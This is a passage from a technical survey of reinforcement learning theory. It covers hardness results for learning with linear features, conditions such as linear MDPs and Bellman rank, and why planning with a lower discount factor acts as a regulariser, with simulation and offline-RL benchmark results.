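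The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause mentions three variables. A state contains a current assignment, and the actions change variables in it. The agent gets more reward by reaching a satisfying assignment quickly. If it fails, its reward is a random bit that is almost always zero, so it can't use the rewards to find a satisfying assignment faster. An algorithm that could find a good policy quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

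Computer scientists widely believe that 3-SAT takes exponential time, even for randomised algorithms. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve all such MDPs in time below roughly

$$\exp\left(\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known algorithms take about $\exp(\min(d,\sqrt H))$. The algorithm in this theorem may query the transition function freely, so the obstacle remains for a model-based learner that has already learned a perfect model.

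Finding a near-optimal policy can remain computationally hard when a whole family of policies, rather than the optimal policy alone, has linear values, as Karimi and Tan (2025) show in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*. For policies that pick the action with the highest score under some set of weights, finding a near-optimal member of the family is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that increase with the score, it takes time exponential in roughly $d^{1/3}$ under the same hypothesis about 3-SAT. Efficient algorithms do exist for learners with a generative model if the values of every policy are linear.

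Even that condition gives a weaker guarantee when it holds only approximately. Weisz and colleagues report that if $d$ features fit the values of all policies to within an error $\eta$, a planner can efficiently get within about $\sqrt d\,\eta$ of optimal, up to factors that depend on the horizon. Guaranteeing an error proportional to $\eta$ again takes exponential effort. With 10,000 features, the efficient planner's error bound is about $100\,\eta$, before the horizon factors.

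### Assumptions that make the cost polynomial

The best-known sufficient condition is that the transitions themselves are linear. In a linear MDP, the rewards are linear in the features, and there are $d$ unknown functions $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ of the next state such that

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s').$$

For any guess $V$ at the value of the next state, the expected value of $V(s')$ is $\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)\left[\sum_{s'}\mu_i(s')V(s')\right]$, where the bracket doesn't depend on the current state or action. The regression target is therefore linear in the features even if $V$ is wrong, which prevents the sixfold growth per step in the earlier example.

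According to Steier, optimistic least-squares value iteration needs about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in linear MDPs with rewards of up to 1 per step. The exponent of $H$ is one higher than in the tabular case. Steier and colleagues removed this difference in 2023 with a method that needs about $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Linearity is a strong assumption, however. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, it means that every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same $d$ distributions. For a robot with 100 features, the same 100 distributions would have to suffice for every position of its arm and every object on the table. Steier warns that the features of an arbitrary neural network violate the assumption, and suggests testing it by fitting linear value functions to some of the data and checking whether their errors in the Bellman equation on the rest grow with the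 horizon.

Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition. It doesn't restrict the transition probabilities directly, but requires that whenever the values at step $h+1$ are linear in the features, the Bellman equation gives values at step $h$ that are linear too. Adding useful features can break this, because the new value functions they allow must then also produce linear values one step earlier. Polynomially many samples are enough under completeness, but the known general methods search over sets of plausible value functions in a way that takes too much computing. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, found an algorithm whose samples and running time are both about

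$$\left(\frac{HdA}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(A)}.$$

This is polynomial in the horizon for any fixed number of actions, but the exponent grows with that number.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on $A$ when the transitions are deterministic, even if the rewards and starting state are random. The learner moves through the episode one step at a time and looks for a small set of policies whose average features span those of all other policies. The rewards it measures under these policies determine the rewards of the rest. If the set of actions is very large, the learner needs a subroutine that finds the highest-scoring action in a given state. The earlier algorithm in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) needed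 a more demanding subroutine for the same setting, one that optimises over all states and actions at once.

The puzzles of Kane and colleagues also have deterministic transitions, random rewards and linear optimal values. They take exponential time, while the problems here take polynomial time, because only the problems here satisfy completeness, which constrains the values a learner computes along the way as well as the correct values. No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm exists for problems with random transitions and many actions.

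Some conditions don't require linearity. Bellman rank, which Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017, is defined for a list of candidate value functions. Each step $h$ has a table with one row for each policy and one column for each candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average error in the Bellman equation at step $h$, over the states that the policy reaches. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these tables.

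Suppose a robot sees camera images, but only which of 10 rooms it is in matters. The average error of a candidate is then the sum, over the rooms, of the chance that the policy reaches the room times the candidate's error there. Ten numbers describe each policy and ten describe each candidate, so the rank is at most 10, however many images there are. A learner can exploit this by repeatedly testing the candidate that predicts the most reward. If the actual reward matches the prediction, the learner is done. If not, the test reveals an error at some step, and the learner discards every candidate that shares it. Each failure at a given step adds a new direction to the table, so there are at most about 10 failures per step, up to logarithmic factors.

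For Bellman rank $M$ and $N$ candidates, this takes about $M^2H^3A\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if the total reward is at most 1. The guarantee requires an environment with few hidden degrees of freedom and a list of candidates that contains the optimal value function. A successor to Bellman rank, the Bellman–Eluder dimension, counts how many times in a row a new distribution of states can reveal an error that the earlier ones missed. Steier describes it as the broadest of these sufficient conditions. Under the same reward bound, its standard algorithm needs episodes in proportion to $H^2$, but its candidates must satisfy completeness. Golowich and Moitra point out that neither algorithm is practical to run in general, because choosing the most promising candidate is a hard optimisation problem.

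### When a model is exponentially cheaper to learn

Model-based learners can similarly eliminate candidate models. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Model-Based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that this sometimes takes exponentially fewer episodes than any method in a broad class of model-free methods.

A lock with 20 switches illustrates the idea. The agent sets one switch up or down at each step. At the end it sees a row of 20 lights, each on if its switch is in the right position, and it earns a reward of 1 if all the lights are on. A model-based learner considers all $2^{20}$ possible locks and can read the right settings off the lights after one episode.

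Sun and colleagues define a model-free learner as one that receives information about a state only through the values or actions that its candidate functions assign to it. Every candidate assigns a value of zero to any final state with some lights off, so all failures give the learner the same information, and each one rules out only one combination. The learner needs about 524,000 episodes on average, and this number doubles with every extra switch.

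The result depends on this definition of "model-free". A Q-learning network receives the lights as input, so the definition doesn't strictly cover it. Still, all its targets are zero until the lock first opens, so nothing in its training connects a light to a switch. Also training the network to predict the lights would solve the problem, but it would then be learning part of a model.

For general model-based learning, Sun and colleagues replace Bellman rank with witness rank, the rank of the same kind of table but with entries that measure how badly each candidate model predicts the next states. They show that witness rank is never larger than Bellman rank, and that the number of episodes needed is polynomial in witness rank, $H$ and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. Witness rank is also small for their locks, which are factored MDPs, meaning that each part of the next state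 depends on only a few parts of the current one.

This guarantee assumes that the true model is on the learner's list. Suppose one light flickers at random, but the lights are steady in every candidate model. The evidence will eventually contradict all the candidates, including the one with the right settings. A value-based guarantee needs a similar assumption, but only about the quantities that affect reward. If the flickering light didn't affect reward, a value function could leave it out.

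### Simple rules with complicated values

The two families also differ in what they have to represent. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020) constructed MDPs in which the state is a single number and the transition function consists of a few straight lines, but the number of pieces needed for the optimal action values grows exponentially with the discount horizon.

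A bet on repeated doubling shows how this can happen. The state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. At the start, the agent can take a safe reward of 1/2 or bet that the state will be above 1/2 after 19 steps, which gives a reward of 1 if correct. The model's graph is just two straight lines, but the correct choice depends on the twentieth binary digit of $s$, so it switches back and forth across more than a million intervals. A shallow network would need a huge number of units to represent this. A network with about 20 layers could do it by applying the doubling rule once per layer, which would amount to running the model.

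Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version. They describe a broad class of MDPs in which small, constant-depth logic circuits can compute the transitions and rewards, but any constant-depth circuit that computes the optimal action values must be exponentially large. They also trained neural networks to approximate all three functions in simulated robot tasks, and found smaller errors for the transitions and rewards than for the optimal action values.

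However, a simple model isn't necessarily useful. In the doubling task, an error of one millionth in the starting state grows to about 0.5 after 19 steps, which makes the prediction worthless. It is also common for the model to be complicated when the value is simple. A model of everything a street camera sees must predict leaves, shadows and pedestrians' clothes, while the value of braking depends on a few distances and speeds.

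A tabular learner's errors in estimating the transition probabilities shrink as it collects more samples. But if a learner's class of models can't express the true transitions, some error remains however much data it collects, and planning over a longer horizon can amplify that error.

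## Bounds and simulations on planning with a lower discount factor

If a longer horizon amplifies a model's errors, a learner with a poor model may do better by planning over a shorter horizon. Jiang and colleagues analysed when this helps a plug-in learner whose guidance discount $\gamma$ is below the evaluation discount $\gamma_e$. They argue that a low guidance discount prevents overfitting because it leaves the planner fewer policies to choose from. The effect is similar to fitting a straight line instead of a wiggly curve to a few noisy points.

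### How many policies could be optimal

Suppose the learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. A policy is eligible at $\gamma$ if some set of transition probabilities would make it optimal at that discount. The plug-in method always returns an eligible policy, so having few eligible policies limits how much a bad sample can worsen its choice.

At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters, and exactly one policy is eligible (if no state has two equally good actions). Raising $\gamma$ can add policies to the list but never removes one. Jiang and colleagues prove this by slowing the MDP down. Suppose a policy is optimal at 0.8 in some MDP. Change the MDP so that at every step the agent stays where it is with probability 5/9 and otherwise moves as before. If the discount is now 0.9, the average discount that builds up before the agent moves is

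$$\frac{\tfrac49\cdot 0.9}{1-\tfrac59\cdot 0.9}=0.8,$$

so each real move costs the same as it did originally. The agent also collects its reward repeatedly while it waits, which doubles the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. The policy is therefore optimal at 0.9 in the slower MDP. For any $\gamma'$ above $\gamma$, the same argument works with a staying probability of $(1-\gamma/\gamma')/(1-\gamma)$.

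When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ policies are eligible. Suppose one state has the highest reward anywhere, another has a lower best reward, and the agent stays forever in whichever of the two it reaches. For any policy on the remaining states, suppose also that the policy's actions lead to the better state and all other actions lead to the worse one. If $\gamma$ is high enough, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate one, so the policy is optimal. Its actions can be chosen freely in all but two states, which gives the bound. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies are eligible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two states' best rewards differ by 0.1, any $\gamma$ above 10/11 is high enough.

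The theorem leaves open how quickly the list grows in between. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated this by drawing random transition probabilities for a fixed reward function until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually, roughly as $11e^{\gamma}-10$, which gives only about 20 policies at $\gamma=0.99$. This is far below 256, probably because random transitions almost never look like the construction in the proof, and because the planner ran only ten sweeps of value iteration, so it planned at most ten steps ahead.

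### A bound with two terms

Let $|\Pi_\gamma|$ be the number of eligible policies, and let the learner have $n$ samples of each state-action pair. Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{planning loss}\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_e}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

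The bracket is the truncation term, the most that any policy could gain from later rewards that the guidance discount underweights. It falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_e$. The rest is the estimation term, the possible loss from planning with estimated transitions. It contains the squared discount horizon, as in the simplest analysis of finite problems, and a factor of 2 because the estimated values of both the best policy and the chosen one can be wrong. The logarithm appears because the estimates have to be accurate for every state, action and eligible policy at once.

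Take $\gamma_e=0.99$, 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.05$, and count all 1,024 policies as eligible. Writing $h$ for the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the guidance discount, the bound becomes

$$100-h+c\,h^2,$$

where $c$ is about 0.052 for 10,000 samples per pair and 0.0052 for a million. It is smallest at $h=1/(2c)$. That is a horizon of about 10 steps ($\gamma\approx0.90$) with 10,000 samples and about 96 steps ($\gamma\approx0.99$) with a million. As in average-reward tasks, a hundred times as much data justifies a horizon ten times as long.

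At these best horizons the bound is still about 95 and 52. No policy can lose more than 100, so 200,000 transitions from a problem with ten states guarantee almost nothing. With a million samples per pair, shortening the horizon from 100 to 96 improves the bound only from 52.2 to 52.1. The minimum lies strictly between the two extremes when $n$ is between roughly 100 and 1.1 million. (Arumugam and colleagues state that the bound is lowest at $\gamma=0$ for anything under 50,000 samples, but this doesn't follow from the formula. With their own estimate of $|\Pi_\gamma|$ and 50,000 samples, it gives 99 at $\gamma=0$ and 92 at $\gamma=0.9$.)

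Both terms are loose. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 four steps later, planning with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99 lowers the value by 0.92, while the truncation term for the same change, with rewards of up to 2, is 190. The estimation term does not use the variance arguments that reduce $h^2$ to $h^{3/2}$ for finite problems.

The number of policies also affects the bound less than the explanation implies. Going from one eligible policy to all 1,024 raises the estimation term by 43%, while going from $\gamma=0$ to 0.99 multiplies $h^2$ by 10,000. Even with 10,000 states and 10 actions, counting every policy instead of one would multiply the term by only about 39. The bound favors short horizons mostly because errors accumulate over time, which would happen even if the eligible sets were not nested.

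Counting policies also requires known rewards, because if rewards could vary along with the transitions, every policy would be eligible at every discount factor. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove a second bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the value functions of the available policies can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. A set of functions that can match pure noise can also overfit. They did not prove that this measure rises with $\gamma$, but its average over 10,000 random MDPs clearly rose.

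### Simulations and the U-shaped curve

For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to 5 of the 10 states with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. A dataset consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions each, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 transitions per state-action pair. They generated 1,000 datasets of each size for every MDP, planned with the model estimated from each dataset at eleven discounts from 0 to 0.99, and computed each policy's loss in the true MDP at a discount of 0.99.

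The loss was a U-shaped function of the guidance discount. Policies planned with very low discounts ignored delayed rewards worth waiting for, and those planned with very high discounts fitted the noise in the data. With more trajectories, the loss fell and the best discount rose. Averaged over all MDPs, the best discount stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which is a discount horizon of under three steps for a task scored over a hundred. The best discount was positively correlated with dataset size in almost every MDP. Arumugam and colleagues later reproduced the U-shape with the same kind of MDP.

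In a related test with known rewards, the policy's value in the estimated model kept rising as $\gamma$ increased to 0.99, while its value in the true MDP rose and then fell. A learner that evaluates its policy in the same model it used for planning would therefore always choose the longest horizon.

The average best discount is a rather imprecise measure. Neighbouring discounts often produce the same policy, and Jiang and colleagues broke ties at random, so an average of 0.6 doesn't mean that 0.7 was worse. The losses in the simulations were only a few units out of 100. For 25 samples per pair, the theorem's bound on the loss is lowest at $\gamma=0$, where it is 99.7. The theorem correctly predicts that more data favours a longer horizon, but a designer can't use it to choose the horizon.

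A similar pattern appeared when the model was exact but computing time was limited. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a tree-search method that estimates values from simulated trajectories starting at the current state. They ran it on RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. They gave the planner 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories and varied their maximum depth, up to about 20 steps. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Episodes usually last hundreds of steps, so even the best depth covered a small part of the task.

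One can choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation when the true MDP is unknown. Jiang and colleagues split the transitions into three parts, planned at each candidate discount with a model estimated from two of them, and scored the resulting policies at $\gamma_e$ in a model estimated from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and picked the discount with the best average score. In 10,000 random MDPs, none of the fixed discounts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best at every dataset size, but cross-validation came close to the best of them at each size.

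The method has a bias that ordinary cross-validation lacks. The value of a policy is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so unbiased estimates of those probabilities can still give biased estimates of the value. A small validation set also tends to make the environment look more deterministic than it is, so a short-sighted policy may score too well.

### Equivalent ways to describe a lower discount

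Several later papers explain the benefit without counting policies. Many of their results follow from one change to the model. Suppose that at each step, with probability $\varepsilon$, the agent lands in a place that depends neither on its current state nor on its action, and let $m$ be the average value of landing there. The Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma_e(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+\gamma_e\,\varepsilon\, m.$$

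The last term is the same for every action, so it shifts all the values by a constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The remaining terms form the Bellman equation of the original MDP with discount $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma_e$. Planning with a discount of 0.9 therefore gives the same policy as planning with 0.99 and expecting such a jump on one step in eleven.

If the jump ends the task, this is the familiar reading of the discount as a survival probability. If it leads to a random state, with all states equally likely, a lower discount acts like a uniform statistical prior. Such a prior adds the same number of imaginary observations of every possible next state, which pulls the estimated probabilities towards equality. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) proved that this prior produces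 the same policy as a suitably lower discount if every state-action pair has the same amount of data.

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to adding imaginary observations equal to 10% of the real ones. A state-action pair with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones, and a pair with 10 gets one. An ordinary prior has a fixed size, so it matters most where data is scarce and fades as data accumulates. A lower discount factor applies the same proportional correction everywhere, however much the learner knows, which is a flaw because real datasets are uneven. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) develops this criticism and proposes setting the strength of the correction separately for each state-action pair.

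A prior that contains real information would be better still. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that faces a series of similar MDPs and gets $m$ samples per state-action pair in each. The learner mixes the transition frequencies observed in the current task with their average over earlier tasks. If no transition probability in any task is more than $\sigma$ away from its average over tasks, the weight on the earlier tasks approaches $1/(\sigma^2m+1)$ as tasks accumulate. With $\sigma=0.1$, this is 91% for 10 samples and 9% for 1,000. In a simulation with 10-state MDPs, putting more weight on the true average model reduced the loss and increased the best planning horizon. Here, data from old environments directly helps in a new one, but only because the environments are known to be similar.

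#### Pessimism about the model

In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) consider all models that differ from a given model only in that, with probability $\varepsilon$, the next state comes from some unknown distribution, the same for every state and action. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case value over these models is the optimal policy of the original model at the lower discount factor $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma_e$.

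This matters in offline learning, where nothing corrects the mistake if the learner overrates an action the dataset barely covers. Most offline methods therefore include pessimism, such as a penalty on uncertain values or a rule that keeps the policy near the recorded actions. Hu and colleagues show that in linear MDPs a lower discount factor alone can provide a guarantee if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset, so four times as much data means half the $\varepsilon$. The guarantee gets worse if the data rarely covers the situations the optimal policy would encounter, and it requires enough data for $\varepsilon$ to be below 1.

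For smaller datasets, the analysis combines a lower discount factor with an explicit penalty for uncertainty. The bound again has a truncation term and an estimation term, but the estimation term now grows as the dataset's coverage gets worse, so the horizon should be shorter when coverage is poor.

The pessimism is crude because the imagined jump is equally likely after an action with a thousand recorded outcomes and after one with none, so it doesn't steer the agent away from the unfamiliar action in particular. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that using one number for all states and actions is coarse, and that it performs worse than the best specialised offline methods.

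#### A penalty on large values

The results so far concern planning with a model. Amit and colleagues found a counterpart for temporal-difference learning, which has none. Its update moves $V(s)$ by a step size times the error $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, and simple algebra turns this error into

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r+\gamma_eV(s')-V(s)-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right].$$

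Apart from a smaller step size and larger rewards, this is an update at the evaluation discount with an extra term that pulls $V(s)$ towards zero. A penalty of $\lambda V(s)^2$ with $\lambda=(\gamma_e-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ would produce the same term. At $\gamma_e=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards grow by 10% and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The equivalence is exact at every update, even if a neural network represents $V$.

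A common alternative to lowering the discount factor, $L_2$ regularisation, penalises the squared parameters of the value function. When the value function is a table and the learner visits every state equally often, the two methods impose the same penalty. With uneven data, a lower discount factor penalises each state in proportion to its visits, so a state that the learner never visits gets no penalty. Rathnam and colleagues found the same flaw in the model-based case.

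### Tests against other regularisers

Amit and colleagues tested both penalties on 1,000 random grids of 4 by 4 cells, with one goal and random rewards elsewhere. The learner estimated the values of a policy that acts at random. With little data, a lower discount reduced the error considerably, and $L_2$ regularisation did about as well. In a separate test where the learner also had to improve its policy, combining the two worked better than either alone.

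The temporal-difference runs may not show the full effect of the discount. With Amit and colleagues' step sizes, 5,000 updates over 16 states remove less than half of the initial error in the overall level of the values at $\gamma=0.99$. The estimates start at zero and stop well short of converging, which is itself a kind of regularisation. Least-squares temporal-difference learning, which solves for the converged values directly, had larger errors at the full discount and benefited from a lower one at every dataset size.

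The benefit was larger when the samples covered the states more evenly, as Amit and colleagues had predicted from the visit-weighted penalty. But $L_2$ regularisation, whose penalty doesn't depend on visits, showed the same pattern, so the weighting can't fully explain it. The benefit was also larger when the influence of the starting state took longer to fade. A short dataset then represents the full range of states poorly, and the estimates vary more from one sample to the next.

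Amit and colleagues also trained TD3, a model-free neural-network method from 2018, on simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and scored the policies by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 worked best; with fewer steps, lower ones generally did better. Whether a lower discount factor or $L_2$ regularisation helped more varied from robot to robot, for no obvious reason.

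#### Adding bad data to a small dataset

In 2022 Hu and colleagues tested offline methods on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. They took 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and added up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table gives scores for TD3+BC, a model-free method that keeps its policy near the recorded actions, and COMBO, a model-based method that penalises values for unfamiliar actions. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100.

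| Method and robot | No random data, $\gamma=0.99$ | No random data, $\gamma=0.95$ | 100 fragments, $\gamma=0.99$ | 100 fragments, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, walker | 62.0 | 52.2 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| TD3+BC, hopper | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| TD3+BC, half-cheetah | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| COMBO, walker | 26.1 | 65.5 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| COMBO, half-cheetah | 32.6 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

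On the walker and the hopper, the lower discount kept scores from collapsing once the dataset contained much random behaviour. On clean walker data it lowered TD3+BC's score by ten points, and on the half-cheetah it made little difference or slightly lowered scores. COMBO's score on the walker rose a lot with the lower discount, even without added noise. Hu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the data that COMBO's learned model generates, which fits the idea that planning over a shorter horizon limits the damage from a bad model. The scores are averages over only three seeds, but the differences of 40 points or more are far larger than the reported spread.

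The best discount factor for TD3+BC rose as Hu and colleagues added more of the better trajectories. It was also higher when they made the method stick more closely to the recorded actions, so lowering the discount factor and staying close to those actions are forms of caution that partly replace each other.

Their test of a lower discount as the only source of pessimism is less convincing. They used SAC-N, an off-policy method with an ensemble of value networks, on recordings of expert demonstrations with a simulated hand. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score for twirling a pen from 3.6 to 97.1, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the score for opening a door from 2.2 to 106.4. The score for moving a ball stayed below 1. The first two gains are large, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the discount, because the ensemble had 50 networks and the paper's introduction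 lists ensembles among the existing conservative methods.

Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount helped more when the data covered the states evenly, while Hu and colleagues found that it helped more when coverage was poor. The experiments used different measures. Amit and colleagues scored value estimates in all states, including those missing from the data, where no discount could help. Hu and colleagues scored the learned policy, which can avoid unfamiliar states and needs good decisions only in the states it visits. Adding random behaviour changes the coverage, but it also makes bad actions a larger share of the data that TD3+BC imitates.

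#### Random actions and smaller policies

Arumugam and colleagues compared planning with a lower discount factor to planning for an agent that takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. The randomness makes it harder for a plan to fit peculiarities of the model. In random MDPs, the curve of loss against $\varepsilon$ was nearly a mirror image of the curve against $\gamma$, and the best $\varepsilon$ fell as data increased. The worst-case losses from the two changes are also almost the same. At $\gamma_e=0.99$ with a perfect model, the bound on the loss from a 10% chance of a random action is about 92, and the truncation term for a 10% cut in the discount factor is about 91.

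They also limited the policy directly. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they trained a neural network to predict the next state and used it to train policies of different sizes. Larger policies kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the real simulation. Limiting policy size leaves the horizon unchanged, so this may suit tasks in which distant rewards matter.

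Which regulariser works best depends partly on the task. In their 2021 paper, Rathnam and colleagues compared three of them on small MDPs designed to favour each one:

- They expected a uniform prior to suit a grid in which most cells connect to many others.
- Planning with random actions should suit a walk beside a cliff, where a fall costs 100 and every other step costs 1, because it teaches the agent to keep its distance.
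- A lower discount should suit a corridor with a reward of 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other, where the agent has to weigh size against distance.

All three predictions held when the data came from random actions, though only weakly for the grid. As more of the recorded actions came from the optimal policy, the ranking on the cliff reversed, and no regulariser helped in the corridor, the task where a lower discount was expected to be the right choice. A more accurate transition model did not reliably produce a better policy.

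### When a short horizon costs little

The truncation term covers the worst case, in which the largest possible reward lies just beyond the horizon. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies properties of an MDP that limit the loss when the model is exact. One is the value variation $\kappa$, the largest difference in optimal value between any two states at the guidance discount, which resembles the span in average-reward tasks. Another is the influence $u$ of the agent's actions, the largest share of the next-state probability that a change of action can shift. It is 0 if actions never affect the next state, and 1 if in some state two actions have no possible next states in common.

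Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of the resulting bounds. With the Blackwell discount (above which the optimal policy no longer changes) as $\gamma_e$, the loss from planning at $\gamma$ is at most

$$\kappa\cdot\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{1-\gamma_e}\cdot\frac{u}{1-\gamma_e(1-u)}.$$

For $\gamma_e=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the middle factor is 9. If $\kappa$ is 10, its largest possible value, and $u=1$, the bound is 90, the same as the old truncation term. If all states have values within 1 of each other, the bound falls to 9. Reducing the agent's influence $u$ has much less effect unless $u$ is tiny. The last factor is still 0.92 at $u=0.1$ and only drops to a half at about $u=0.01$. A short horizon is therefore safe mainly when no state is much better than any other, because a bad move then does little lasting harm.

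Lefebvre and Durand tighten the 2015 bound by counting the agent's influence only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree, and they add a similar bound on the loss from estimation errors. In simulations, their combined bound was tighter than the 2015 bound in roughly 80% or more of the random MDPs, whatever the discount factor. A learner can't compute the combined bound because it depends on the true MDP, so its main use is to help a designer judge whether a short horizon suits the type of problem. For example, a recommender system can plan one step at a time if today's recommendation doesn't affect how a customer responds to later ones.

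The same simulations suggest that random MDPs are an easy test for short horizons. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 of them with 10 states and 3 possible next states per action. Even with the full state visible, planning at $\gamma=0$ lost only about 4% of the optimal value on average. Jiang and colleagues used MDPs with 5 possible next states, where the effects of the agent's choices probably fade even faster. A planner loses little by ignoring the future in such problems, so the best discounts of 0.4 to 0.65 can't be used to predict the best discounts for mazes or assembly tasks, where one wrong turn can lose the agent all of its reward.

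#### When the agent can't see the whole state

To study partial observability, Lefebvre and Durand merged the 10 states of each random MDP into fewer observations, so the agent could not tell some states apart. The Blackwell discount tended to fall as the number of observations fell from 10 to 1, meaning a shorter horizon was enough to find the best policy. With a single observation, planning at $\gamma=0$ was optimal. When several states look alike, an action's effect on the next observation is an average over those states, which makes different actions' effects look more similar.

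They also trained agents with PPO, a widely used neural-network method, to balance a pole on a moving cart. They added noise to the sensors and trained ten agents for each combination of three noise levels and five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. Without noise, agents with a discount factor of 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, a lower discount factor could do better than 0.98, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

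The merged MDPs leave out one reason to plan further ahead when the state is hidden, which is to gather information. They treat all states behind an observation as equally likely, whatever the agent saw before, so the agent can't learn more about the state by remembering past observations. A doctor who orders a test, or a rover that drives closer to a rock to get a better reading, gives up some reward now for information that can increase reward later. An agent with memory might therefore need a longer horizon under partial observability, which these simulations couldn't have shown.

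## Experiments with neural networks on long tasks

A planner that ignores the distant future loses little in a random MDP with ten states, but it would lose everything in a task where a robot arm must put eight cubes in place, because that task takes hundreds of steps and succeeds only once the last cube is in position. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard offline methods can learn such tasks if they are simply given enough data.

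### A thousand times more data

The experiments used four simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which the agent must reach a given goal from wherever it starts. One is the task with eight cubes. In two others, the arm solves a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where each press also flips the neighbouring buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. Scripts produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons and walking to random places, without regard to the test goals. The datasets ranged from 1 million transitions, a common size in offline learning, to 1 billion.

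Park and colleagues also removed some difficulties that have nothing to do with the horizon. The networks received exact positions instead of camera images, and the test goals stayed within what the data covered. They trained four standard methods:

- Flow behavioural cloning (flow BC) imitates the recorded actions.
- IQL learns values by bootstrapping, but only from actions that appear in the data.
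- SAC+BC also bootstraps, and penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions.
- CRL learns values without bootstrapping. It trains a network to distinguish states that came later on the same trajectory from random ones.

None of the standard methods ever succeeded with eight cubes, and none averaged more than 20%, or one goal out of five, on either puzzle. On the 20-button puzzle with a billion transitions, IQL reached the first goal 97% of the time and never reached the other four. It had done as well with 10 million transitions, so a hundred times more data did not improve its results. A standard method did well only in the maze, where CRL averaged 76% with 100 million transitions, though its results varied a lot between random seeds.

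Larger networks didn't fix this. Park and colleagues enlarged SAC+BC up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, and the largest version took eight days to train. Some scores rose, but it still couldn't solve the task with eight cubes. They also tried transformers, more expressive policies, more value networks, weight decay, larger batches, other learning rates, slower target updates and five times as much training. Several of these helped in the maze, but none helped much on all the tasks. The discount stayed at 0.999 throughout, so the experiments don't show what a different $\gamma$ would have done.

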